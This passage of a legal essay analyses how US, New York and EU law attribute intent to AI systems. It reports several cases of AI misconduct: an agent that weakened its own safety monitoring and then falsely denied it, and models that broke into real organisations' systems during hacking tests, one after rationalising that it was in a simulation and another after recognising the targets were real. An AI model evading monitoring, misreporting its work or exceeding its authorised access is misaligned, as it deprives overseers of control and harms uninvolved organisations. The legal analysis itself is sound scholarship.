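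The belief condition is difficult to apply because the program does not predict what its act will cause. Ashton and Franklin reply that training made the act more likely because the act tended to bring about the rewarded result. They conclude that we can call the program intentional only if we consider it together with its training environment. This loosens Ashton's 2021 position, which required an agent to predict results with its own causal model.

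The argument succeeds against the idea that intent needs deliberation, but its appeal to training would also attribute intent in cases where we usually don't. Evolution favoured opossums that play dead because it fooled predators, yet we do not usually conclude that the opossum means to fool anyone. The first CoinRun program shows the same weakness. Its training rewarded it for getting coins, which suggests that it aimed to get them, but it ran past a coin placed in front of it. When training and behaviour point to different aims, behaviour under changed conditions better predicts what the program will do, while the training record is more useful for judging the developer.

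### Prediction or cause

The test from Ward and colleagues is compatible with Dennett's criterion, although it examines what an act depended on rather than how well an attribution predicts. Dennett never thought it enough for an attribution to fit past behaviour, and guaranteeing the sale checks the attribution of an aim in a new situation, where it could fail. In this respect the test strengthens the intentional stance, but it cannot separate every pair of aims. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an observer can predict an agent in new environments from its behaviour alone, even if a model of the world guides what the agent does.

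The causal test is also not enough on its own. A thermostat passes it, since it stops calling for heat if we guarantee that the room will be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and hold that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. This brings back Dennett's demand for extensive prediction. The regulator also needs the intentional stance to design the experiment, because she has to judge how the agent will interpret her added sentence.

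The test adds evidence about Davidson's question of which reason led to the action. This is valuable in law because a statute that prohibits a false statement made "in order to" obtain a sale applies only if the statement was made for that reason. Under such a rule, it might be enough to show that the statement depended on the sale, whether or not the model really has desires.

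## California's frontier AI law and the crimes a human would have committed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, describes some model behavior in words that normally imply intent, though it never mentions a model's intent. It became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. One of the law's definitions compares what a model does with human crimes, and another concerns models that deceive their developers.

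### The comparison with a human

California's law compares a model's conduct with a human's in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human supervision. In the last case, the conduct must either be a cyberattack or be something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretence (obtaining property by lying), "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The human comparison doesn't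 apply to cyberattacks, although the federal hacking statute has its own intent requirement.

California's Penal Code applies to persons, and a model is not one, so a definition that referred to models committing murder might cover nothing. Putting a human in the model's place avoids this problem but does not settle what that human would be thinking. The human's mental state matters because the Penal Code requires in every crime a "union, or joint operation of act and intent, or criminal negligence". The table gives the mental element of each crime as California's statutes and courts define it.

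| Crime | What the person does | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Unlawfully kills someone | Intends to kill, or knowingly endangers life and consciously disregards the danger |
| Assault | Does something likely to result in force against someone | Acts wilfully, aware of facts that would show a reasonable person the likely result; need not intend an injury |
| Extortion | Obtains property by force or threats | Intends to use force or fear to obtain it |
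| Theft by false pretence | Obtains property by a false statement on which the owner relies | Intends to deceive the owner into handing it over |

Suppose a model that sets drug doses for several hospitals confuses two units of measurement and kills 60 patients. A pharmacist who made the same mistake would not be a murderer unless she knew she was endangering lives. If we ignored the mental element, every fatal accident on this scale would count as murder, and the legislature could have covered accidents more simply by writing "causing death". A regulator therefore has to establish the mental element. The regulator could imagine a human doing the same outward acts and infer what that human would have intended, or could ask what the model itself believed and aimed at, and then apply the definition of the crime as if the model were human.

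### A false invoice

In an invented case, a crane rental company lets a model handle its billing without review. The model sends a builder a $40,000 invoice for a crane that never left the yard, and the builder pays. The model's files contain the original booking, the builder's cancellation and a yard log showing the crane idle. One invoice is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but the model might do the same to a great many customers at once. The invoice was false and the builder relied on it, so the only open question is whether there was an intention to deceive him.

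If the regulator imagines a human, she pictures a billing clerk who had the same files and sent the same invoice. The clerk may have been stealing for his employer, or he may have billed from the booking without noticing the cancellation. Substituting a human does not change the fact that several aims can fit one act. More evidence would help, such as a reply to the builder's query containing a delivery date and a claim that the driver had collected a signature, when there had been no delivery. Jurors would probably convict a clerk who wrote this, because people seldom invent a signature by accident.

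Language models sometimes fill gaps with plausible details, so a model that has to account for a delivery may make up a signature, much as it might make up a reference in an essay. The jurors' inference depends on what they know about people, who usually remember what they have just read and have reasons to want money. Imagining a clerk in the model's place assumes these traits whether or not the model shares them, so some of the model's errors will look like theft. The comparison can also miss real cases. If the model sent 30,000 slightly inflated invoices in an afternoon, we would assume that a clerk who did the same had been careless, since nobody could have checked so many against the log, but the model might have checked every one.

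If the regulator examines the model itself, she can start with its beliefs. She could ask one fresh copy whether the crane was available for hire that month and another whether the driver is owed wages for delivering it. If both answers imply that the crane stayed in the yard, the model probably had that information when it wrote the invoice.

She could test for an aim by adding a note to the file saying that the builder checks every invoice against his own gate records. A model that charged for the crane to get money by deception would then have a reason to leave the charge out, because the builder would notice it. A model that merely copies bookings should still include it. The note might also make the model more careful, but then mistakes in the builder's favour should become rarer too. If only the overcharges disappear, the model's conduct depends on whether the builder can be fooled,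 which is close to the intent that theft by false pretence requires.

This better predicts what the model will do to other customers, but it requires time and access to the model. It is also open to the objection that models have no aims, in which case this part of the definition would never apply. Courts generally try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect. That is a reason to accept that a model can satisfy the clause, but it isn't evidence that models have minds.

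The wording of the clause favours imagining a human, since it refers to what the conduct *would* constitute. We could still give the imagined clerk the model's whole pattern of behaviour, including its behaviour in the tests, because the clause doesn't limit us to one invoice. If a clerk charged for idle cranes only when customers couldn't check, no juror would believe he was careless. Reading the clause this way means using the intentional stance to infer intent from behaviour, while leaving open whether the model truly has any.

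### What the attribution triggers

SB 53 places duties on developers. It does not put a model on trial, or make its developer guilty of theft, when the model does something that resembles theft. The main duties of large developers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that fails to comply.

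The human comparison affects these duties at two points. First, a developer's framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risks, so it must cover the risk that a model will steal from customers on a huge scale, but perhaps not the risk that it will make billing errors on the same scale. Second, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises is a critical safety incident.

The intentional stance works well for writing the framework because the developer only has to estimate what its model might do over many cases, not prove what the model intended on a particular occasion. Reporting is harder because someone has to classify a single event.

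A mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken conviction, so weaker evidence can justify a report. Suppose that missing a real incident is nine times as bad as filing an unnecessary report. To minimise expected harm, a company should then report whenever the probability of a real incident is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

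The lower threshold also allows for some doubt about machine minds. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can have aims of the relevant kind, and an 80 per cent chance that, if it can, this one meant to deceive the builder. The combined probability is 24 per cent, which is enough for a report but far too low for a conviction. An official who is certain that models have no such aims would put the probability at zero, too low for any threshold, and would have to rely on the imagined human instead.

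The legal consequence should not change what counts as having an intention. If an interpretationist demanded less predictive success for a rule that requires a report than for one that imposes a penalty, the same model would have an intention under one rule and lack it under the other. When the consequence is lighter, we may not need to be as sure that the model has the intention.

The 10 per cent threshold also does little to help the attorney general. To penalise a company for failing to report, the state would have to prove that a reportable incident took place, and the ordinary standard of proof in California's civil courts is "more likely than not". New York deals with this problem in the reporting duty itself. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a developer there will have 72 hours to report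 once it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days.

### Deceiving the developer

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has put in place. The deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

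This clause makes no comparison with a human, so a regulator can't rely on an imagined clerk and has to decide whether the words describe the model's aim or only the effect of what it does. "Deceptive" could describe an effect, as it does in federal advertising law, but "to subvert" more naturally describes a purpose. If a model gives a confused account of its work and a monitor misses something as a result, it would be odd to say that the model used deceptive techniques to subvert the monitor.

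In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the monitoring of its own activity during a coding task and then falsely denied doing so. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company left open whether the agent was overzealous in following instructions or OpenAI's models have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

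OpenAI gave some support for the first explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. But a model with the goal of avoiding monitoring might look for such permission. OpenAI was developing tests for this possibility, which it called "motivated reasoning", The Vanguard USA reported.

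If the agent was overzealous, it weakened the monitoring because it thought it was allowed to, which may be dangerous but is not deception. The false denial then needs a separate explanation, since an agent that believed it had permission had nothing to hide. It may have given a wrong account of its work. If the agent instead tends to evade monitoring, one aim explains both acts, because the denial would help keep the monitoring weak. This is also the explanation that fits the words "to subvert".

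The denial is therefore evidence of evasion, but its strength depends on how often the agent makes similar mistakes. One false denial about monitoring shows very little if the agent also wrongly denies one in five of the harmless changes it makes to programs, but much more if it almost never makes such mistakes. Researchers could also test whether the agent treats a vague instruction as permission to weaken monitoring more readily than as permission to remove a feature unrelated to oversight. An overzealous agent should do both about equally often.

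People described the agent's denial in words that differ in whether they imply deceit. OpenAI wrote that the agent "falsely claimed" it had left the monitoring alone, according to the ABC News account in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters, in The Straits Times, wrote that the agent claimed this "incorrectly", which could describe an honest mistake. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the agent "lied". Lying requires knowing that the statement is false, and usually intending someone to believe it. Williams may be right, but he assumed an answer to a question the company was still investigating.

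Some of the clause's other conditions are easier to apply. The agent was doing internal work for OpenAI, so the false answer probably counts as "against the frontier developer", and nobody had designed the task to bring out deception. The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the most doubtful. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not consider the incident one of its most severe. But the agent's aim matters here too, because clearer instructions might stop an overzealous agent, while one that tends to evade monitoring could be expected to do it again when more was at stake.

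This gives developers an incentive to investigate slowly. The developer is the first to decide whether an incident meets the definition, and as long as it has no satisfying explanation for the incident, it can reasonably maintain that nobody has shown deception. A developer that investigates quickly and finds evidence of evasion must report the incident, a duty it might have avoided by investigating slowly.

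### New York's two versions

New York's legislature at first chose wording that depended less on deception. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, covers a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and whose conduct would be a crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human committed it. That is broader than California's list of four crimes and would include arson and kidnapping.

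By naming mental states, the bill made it harder to argue that they are irrelevant. But it may have named them only to select the more serious crimes and leave out offences that require no guilty mind. The word "conduct" adds to the uncertainty because New York's Penal Law defines it as an act or omission together with "its accompanying mental state". If that definition applied, the imagined human would need to have the model's state of mind as well as perform its acts, which would be impossible if the model had none. However, the RAISE Act is in the General Business Law, where the Penal Law's definitions do not automatically apply, and "gross negligence" is not among the mental states the Penal Law defines.

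The bill's reporting rule was simpler and did not require a finding of deception. Developers had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the bill set at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. OpenAI's agent would meet the first part of this test if nobody had asked it to weaken the monitoring, whatever its reason. A regulator would still need evidence of the increased risk.

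Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. DWT reports that she had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's definitions almost word for word, including the four crimes and the deception clause. This makes it easier for developers to comply in both states, but it replaces a rule about behaviour nobody requested with one that may require a finding about the model's aim. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

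### Rules that include effects

The European Union's AI Act treats deception differently. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited companies from selling or using an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

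Because of the words "or the effect", a regulator need not show that anyone wanted to distort people's decisions. If a model that sells loans misleads borrowers into taking on debts they cannot repay, the regulator can rely on what happened to them. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the company also need not have intended to cause significant harm. But "purposefully" still applies to the manipulative techniques, and perhaps to the deceptive ones, and Article 5 does not specify whose purpose counts. If it must be the company's, a model that learned during training to manipulate people, without anyone's knowledge, might fall outside the prohibition. If the system's own purpose is enough, the regulator again needs a way to identify the system's aims.

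Violating Article 5 of the EU AI Act also has much heavier consequences than violating California's law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So a law with a lenient mental requirement can still carry heavy penalties. The EU limits Article 5 mainly by requiring significant harm.

Three US agencies left the model's aim out of their definition of a "control incident". On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for companies that train and test very capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or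 security measures its operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

OpenAI's agent would probably fit this definition under either of the company's explanations, since an agent that treats a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring hasn't been told to weaken it. People could still dispute what the instructions covered, but they can settle that by reading them.

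The definition has its own drawback, because it excludes actions that an outsider caused. If the billing model read an email in which a thief had hidden an instruction to charge for idle cranes, the false invoice would count as instructed, although the builder would lose the same $40,000. An investigator also might not know which kind of incident she has until she finds the email, which may take some time.

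The agencies still recommend that voluntary reports focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. A company can therefore report first and investigate the explanation afterwards. Under California's deception clause, it may need the explanation to know whether it has to report at all.

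## Computer intrusions by AI agents under a statute that requires intent

Under the main US hacking statute, whether anyone broke the law depends on intent, so an investigator cannot put off explaining why an intrusion happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A person who did this deliberately would have committed a federal crime, but nobody at either company appears to have wanted an intrusion.

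### What the statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" commits any of several offences. The table lists the ones most likely to matter for an AI agent. In practice, a "protected" computer is almost any computer connected to the internet.

| Provision | What the person does | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information | Intends the access |
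| (a)(4) | Accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains something of value by fraud | Acts knowingly and with intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program or command that damages a protected computer | Knows of the sending and intends the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accesses a protected computer without authorisation and damages it | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
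| (a)(5)(C) | Accesses a protected computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss | Intends the access; need not foresee the damage |

Victims who sue for their losses must show a violation of the same statute, so intent matters in civil cases too. When Congress revised the law in 1986, it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the provision on obtaining information. The Senate committee did not want to punish people who accessed someone else's files by mistake.

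On 3 August 2026, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. The next day, an appeals court ruled on an AI agent under the same statute, but its decision concerned access. In November, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, still called intent "the tricky part".

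### The developer

Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could accuse the developer of recklessness. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and left the test environment with one outside connection, which might amount to disregarding a known risk. But in (a)(5)(B) recklessness concerns only the damage, and the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally. The programmer Laurie Voss makes this point in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026) and concludes that nobody can be charged under the statute.

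Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which software did more than its maker intended. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. He did not mean to cause damage, but he wrote the program to enter computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. He therefore intended intrusions of that kind, even if he never chose the individual computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent an update to its customers' cars but did not intend the damage. OpenAI, however, had tried to keep its models inside the test. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* compares reducing the safeguards to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, and removing the brakes does not by itself make the crash a crime.

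The developer's knowledge could weaken this defence. In May 2026, OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper on a hacking test. OpenAI's models were later taking that test when they entered Hugging Face's systems. Voss reports that one earlier model captured 210 of the test's hidden targets, but reached 90 of them through a weakness other than the assigned one. That result gave OpenAI reason to expect its models to look for other ways to succeed, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected them to break into another company.

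Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That description is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge than to its definition of recklessness. Calo added that it should now be easier to prove that a developer could have anticipated such an incident, since these incidents have begun to happen.

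A developer might also deliberately avoid learning about its agent's intrusions. The law firm advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (Alston & Bird, 2026) points to the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it. The US Supreme Court requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that suspected intrusions and told its staff not to read the logs might meet this test, but merely failing to read them would not be enough.

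The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on California law instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports that experts called it the first public case of its kind. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without authorisation, and that LASST does not claim to have been hacked itself. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

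The California statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. That fits a developer better than the federal wording does, because a company can cause an intrusion it did not carry out. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still needs evidence that OpenAI acted knowingly, which the loss of that defence doesn't prove. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok.

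### The user, and the Amazon ruling

Most agents act for an outside customer, although the models in the July incidents did not. Suppose a caterer asks an agent to find out what a rival charges for weddings, and the agent guesses a password and copies the rival's private price list.

If she told the agent to break in, she intended the access and used the agent as a tool. If she told it to get the prices "however you can", Alston & Bird thinks a court might ask whether a break-in was foreseeable enough to make her a knowing participant. This would stretch the statute, because people often don't intend what they could have foreseen. If she wanted only published prices and had no reason to expect a break-in, she did not intend one. An executive order of June 2026 directs federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI for hacking, but it does not change these requirements.

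An appeals court ruling in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, makes the user's state of mind more important. Perplexity offers a browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not authorise the company's AI products to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions for the next step, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site. On 4 August the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set that order aside because it thought that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

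The ruling does not settle how to find intent, because nobody disputed that the users wanted the assistant to shop on Amazon, or that Perplexity had built it for such tasks. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

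The ruling also depended on how the product worked. In the July incidents, the models were working for the companies that tested them, and they entered computers without going through a customer's browser. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what a provider does to help its users' agents. A provider that does too much may become the one who accesses the computer, but nobody yet knows where that limit is.

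If a court extended the ruling to the caterer, she would be the person who accessed her rival's computer, but she would not have done so intentionally. The agent aimed at the price list, but the statute could not apply to the agent. Techdirt wrote that the challenge after the ruling is to work out which person did the accessing, but in the caterer's case, identifying that person would not establish intent.

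### The model

The Ninth Circuit held that the Perplexity assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It reasoned that "whoever" means a person. The statute's definition of "person" ends with "legal or other entity", which a lawyer might stretch to cover a program, but everything else on the list is a human being or an organisation. A court is therefore very unlikely to convict a model.

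Above the Law argues that OpenAI's models were deliberately trying to enter Hugging Face's systems, and that the statute requires nothing more. Voss replies that this effectively makes the agent a person. But a court can find that a program had an aim without making it a defendant, just as Sartor would let a program's mistake affect a contract without giving the program any rights.

There is fairly good evidence that the models had an aim. According to OpenAI, they concluded that Hugging Face probably held data for the test they were taking, and broke in to get it. That resembles what Ashton calls means-end intent, which does not require malice. Researchers could check this with Ward and colleagues' test, by giving the models the data in advance and seeing whether they still broke in.

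A finding of intent would still not make OpenAI guilty. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that this depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose argument Voss reports, points out that models are not employees. He illustrates the rule with a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were pursuing the goal the company had set, by means it had forbidden, so they look more like the first bouncer. But the comparison has no legal effect without a rule that treats models as employees. Weil prefers strict liability, which would make the developer pay regardless of anyone's intent.

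### A model that mistook real targets for simulated ones

Attributing mental states to a model can also excuse it. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration that Anthropic had not noticed gave the models internet access, and their searches led them to real organisations.

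Suppose a client hires a security tester to break into its network but gives her the wrong address, so she enters a stranger's network instead. She meant to access the computer, but not to do so without authorisation. Since Congress wanted to exclude mistaken entry, she probably has a defence, even if a more careful tester would have checked the address.

If the model's state of mind counts, the same reasoning should apply to the model. If we attribute to it the aim of entering a computer, we must also consider its belief that the computer was part of the exercise. But the three incidents involved three different models, and this excuse fits some of them better than others.

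The explanation that the agent mistook a real target for part of an exercise best fits the case of an internal research model. The model eventually noticed that the computer it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Because its behaviour changed when its belief did, the mistake is a good explanation for what it had done until then.

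Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had initially reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' dates showed the year 2026, and never reconsidered. An honest mistake usually negates intent, even if the mistake is unreasonable. But a person who suspected the truth and dismissed that suspicion on such poor grounds might well be reckless.

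Opus 4.7 has the weakest excuse. It attacked the same company in four runs, and in all four it carried on after recognising that the company's system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. If it believed that the company had agreed to take part, it made a mistake of fact, which might excuse it. But a belief that the exercise entitled it to attack a company that had not agreed would be a mistake of law, which rarely excuses anyone. Anthropic attributes all the continued attacks to the assumption that real systems were part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

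These accounts of belief rest largely on what the models wrote as they worked, which can be a poor guide to why they acted. Researchers could check these accounts by restarting each run just before the intrusion and adding clear evidence that the target was real and had not agreed to the test. A model that then stopped would have a much better claim to the excuse than one that broke in as often as before. Anthropic did not run such a comparison, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. Any finding about belief would also have to concern the particular run.

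If the law attributed the model's state of mind to its developer, the model's false belief that its targets were simulated would create a loophole. Anthropic's instructions had helped to cause that belief. A less scrupulous company could tell all its agents that their targets were simulated, then use their false belief as a defence. A court could prevent this by considering what the company itself knew. By its own account, Anthropic did not know that its models could reach the internet, so it had no intent either. The affected organisations would therefore have no claim under the federal statute, even though the model in the most serious incident had obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a real database.

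### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies liable without proof that they intended an intrusion. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for developers and for operators, the people or companies that run an agent. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not implement reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.

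The rule for developers is close to a negligence standard. A company that tests its models' hacking skills knows that they can hack, so most disputes would concern the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have prevented its incidents by checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran. A court might therefore hold it liable under the bill, even though the company did not mean to enter a real organisation's computers and, in some of the runs, neither did the model.

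It is unclear who has to be reckless under the operator's rule. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would have to decide whether a program consciously disregarded a risk, as Mythos 5 perhaps did. If it describes the operator, the court can examine a human decision. Hawley seems to have meant the operator. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the caterer who asked only for published prices would probably not be liable, and her rival would have to pursue the developer.

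Hawley also described the rule for developers as covering agents designed "in a reckless fashion". But recklessness normally requires awareness of a danger, and a developer can have "reason to know" of a danger without being aware of it. The difference matters because Murphy said the heads of AI companies could face prison. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop anyone who commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence. Attempt and conspiracy normally require intent, so a court would still have to find intent in some of those cases.

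The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed what would happen if it did. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals to regulate AI further.

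## Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat AI conduct as intentional

The AI Agent Accountability Act would reduce what victims have to prove about intent. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, think courts could achieve much the same result with doctrines they already use. In *The Phantom Agent*, which the Stanford centre published in May 2026, they propose that courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and hold a person or company responsible for it. They reject the view that a machine's behaviour has no bearing on intent because machines lack consciousness, and they also oppose making machines legal persons.

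### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay start from the premise that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe what went on in someone's mind. If so, a court need only decide whether treating a language model's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the rule, not whether the model really has intentions.

Their clearest support comes from contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a note agreeing to sell his farm for $50,000 and later said he had been joking. Virginia's highest court made him sell because a reasonable buyer would have taken him seriously.

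Statutes on electronic contracts apply the same idea when no human has read the terms. Under *Section 14* of Massachusetts's electronic transactions law, two programs can make a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a model law in 2024 that also covers non-deterministic systems, so the randomness in a language model's replies would not by itself prevent the model from making a contract. Gervais and Nay hold that the necessary intent comes from the decision to use the system for such deals.

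These rules show that a contract can bind someone who never intended its terms, but not that the law treats the program as intending anything. The drafters of the uniform act behind most of the state statutes regarded an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, although they accepted that courts might read the definition more broadly if programs learned to act autonomously.

The premise is harder to defend in criminal law. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court treated intent as something juries infer from circumstances. Joseph Morissette had collected rusting bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge told the jury that this was no defence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury should have decided what Morissette believed.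 His conduct and the Air Force's loss were the same whatever he believed, so the Court must have regarded his belief as a fact to discover. Inferring a belief from circumstances is different from constructing one because a policy requires it.

### The stance as a practical necessity

Gervais and Nay use the intentional stance to explain why courts cannot ignore the apparent aims of AI systems. They argue that when a system adapts to its circumstances and keeps working towards something, it is impractical to describe it mechanically, and people naturally explain it by its goals. They call this a rational response, not a mistake.

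Gervais and Nay also say that the stance was optional for most of the history of computing. That is doubtful, since Dennett introduced it for chess computers whose designers could no longer predict their moves from the program. The difference today is that more people have to deal with such machines and can lose more when they do.

Gervais and Nay offer two reasons why the stance should matter in law, and only the first concerns prediction. The first is that courts already treat persistence and adaptation as signs of purpose in people. The second is that people trust a system that seems to have purposes, and may be harmed by trusting it. But a chatbot can gain a user's trust by seeming to care, even if assuming that it cares does not help predict what it will do next. The harm is a good reason to regulate such a chatbot, but it is not evidence that the chatbot has an aim.

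As further support, Gervais and Nay observe that statutes and judges already use intentional language about machines. One of their examples is the phrase "intended purpose" in the EU's AI Act. But the Act defines this as the use the *provider* intends for the system, so the phrase refers to a human purpose.

The philosopher John Searle objected that any meaning in a computer's states comes from the people who design it. Gervais and Nay reply that this hardly matters to lawyers, because the law has never required intent to be original. A corporation's intent is derivative too, and courts still act on it. This is a fair answer to Searle, but it makes their argument depend on how corporations come to have intent.

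### Fifty broken servers and a hundred negotiations

*The Phantom Agent* also reports two experiments on whether AI agents show the signs from which courts infer intent in people. In one, an agent had to build a web server that other programs could use after proving their identity. As it worked, the test environment created up to four kinds of problem: missing software, files the agent had no permission to use, an occupied network port, and settings that became corrupted partway through. The order and severity of the problems varied at random across 50 trials.

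The agent never switched objectives, and it rarely just repeated a command that had failed. When the usual tools were unusable, it sometimes changed programming language or wrote security code by hand. It completed the task most often when all four problems occurred together. Gervais and Nay think this is because small repairs were then hopeless, so the agent had to rethink its whole approach. In several trials where it gave up, it had already written complete code that could not run because of the problems the test had created. Gervais and Nay compare this to an attempted crime that fails for reasons outside the criminal's control, since failure does not show that the criminal lacked a purpose.

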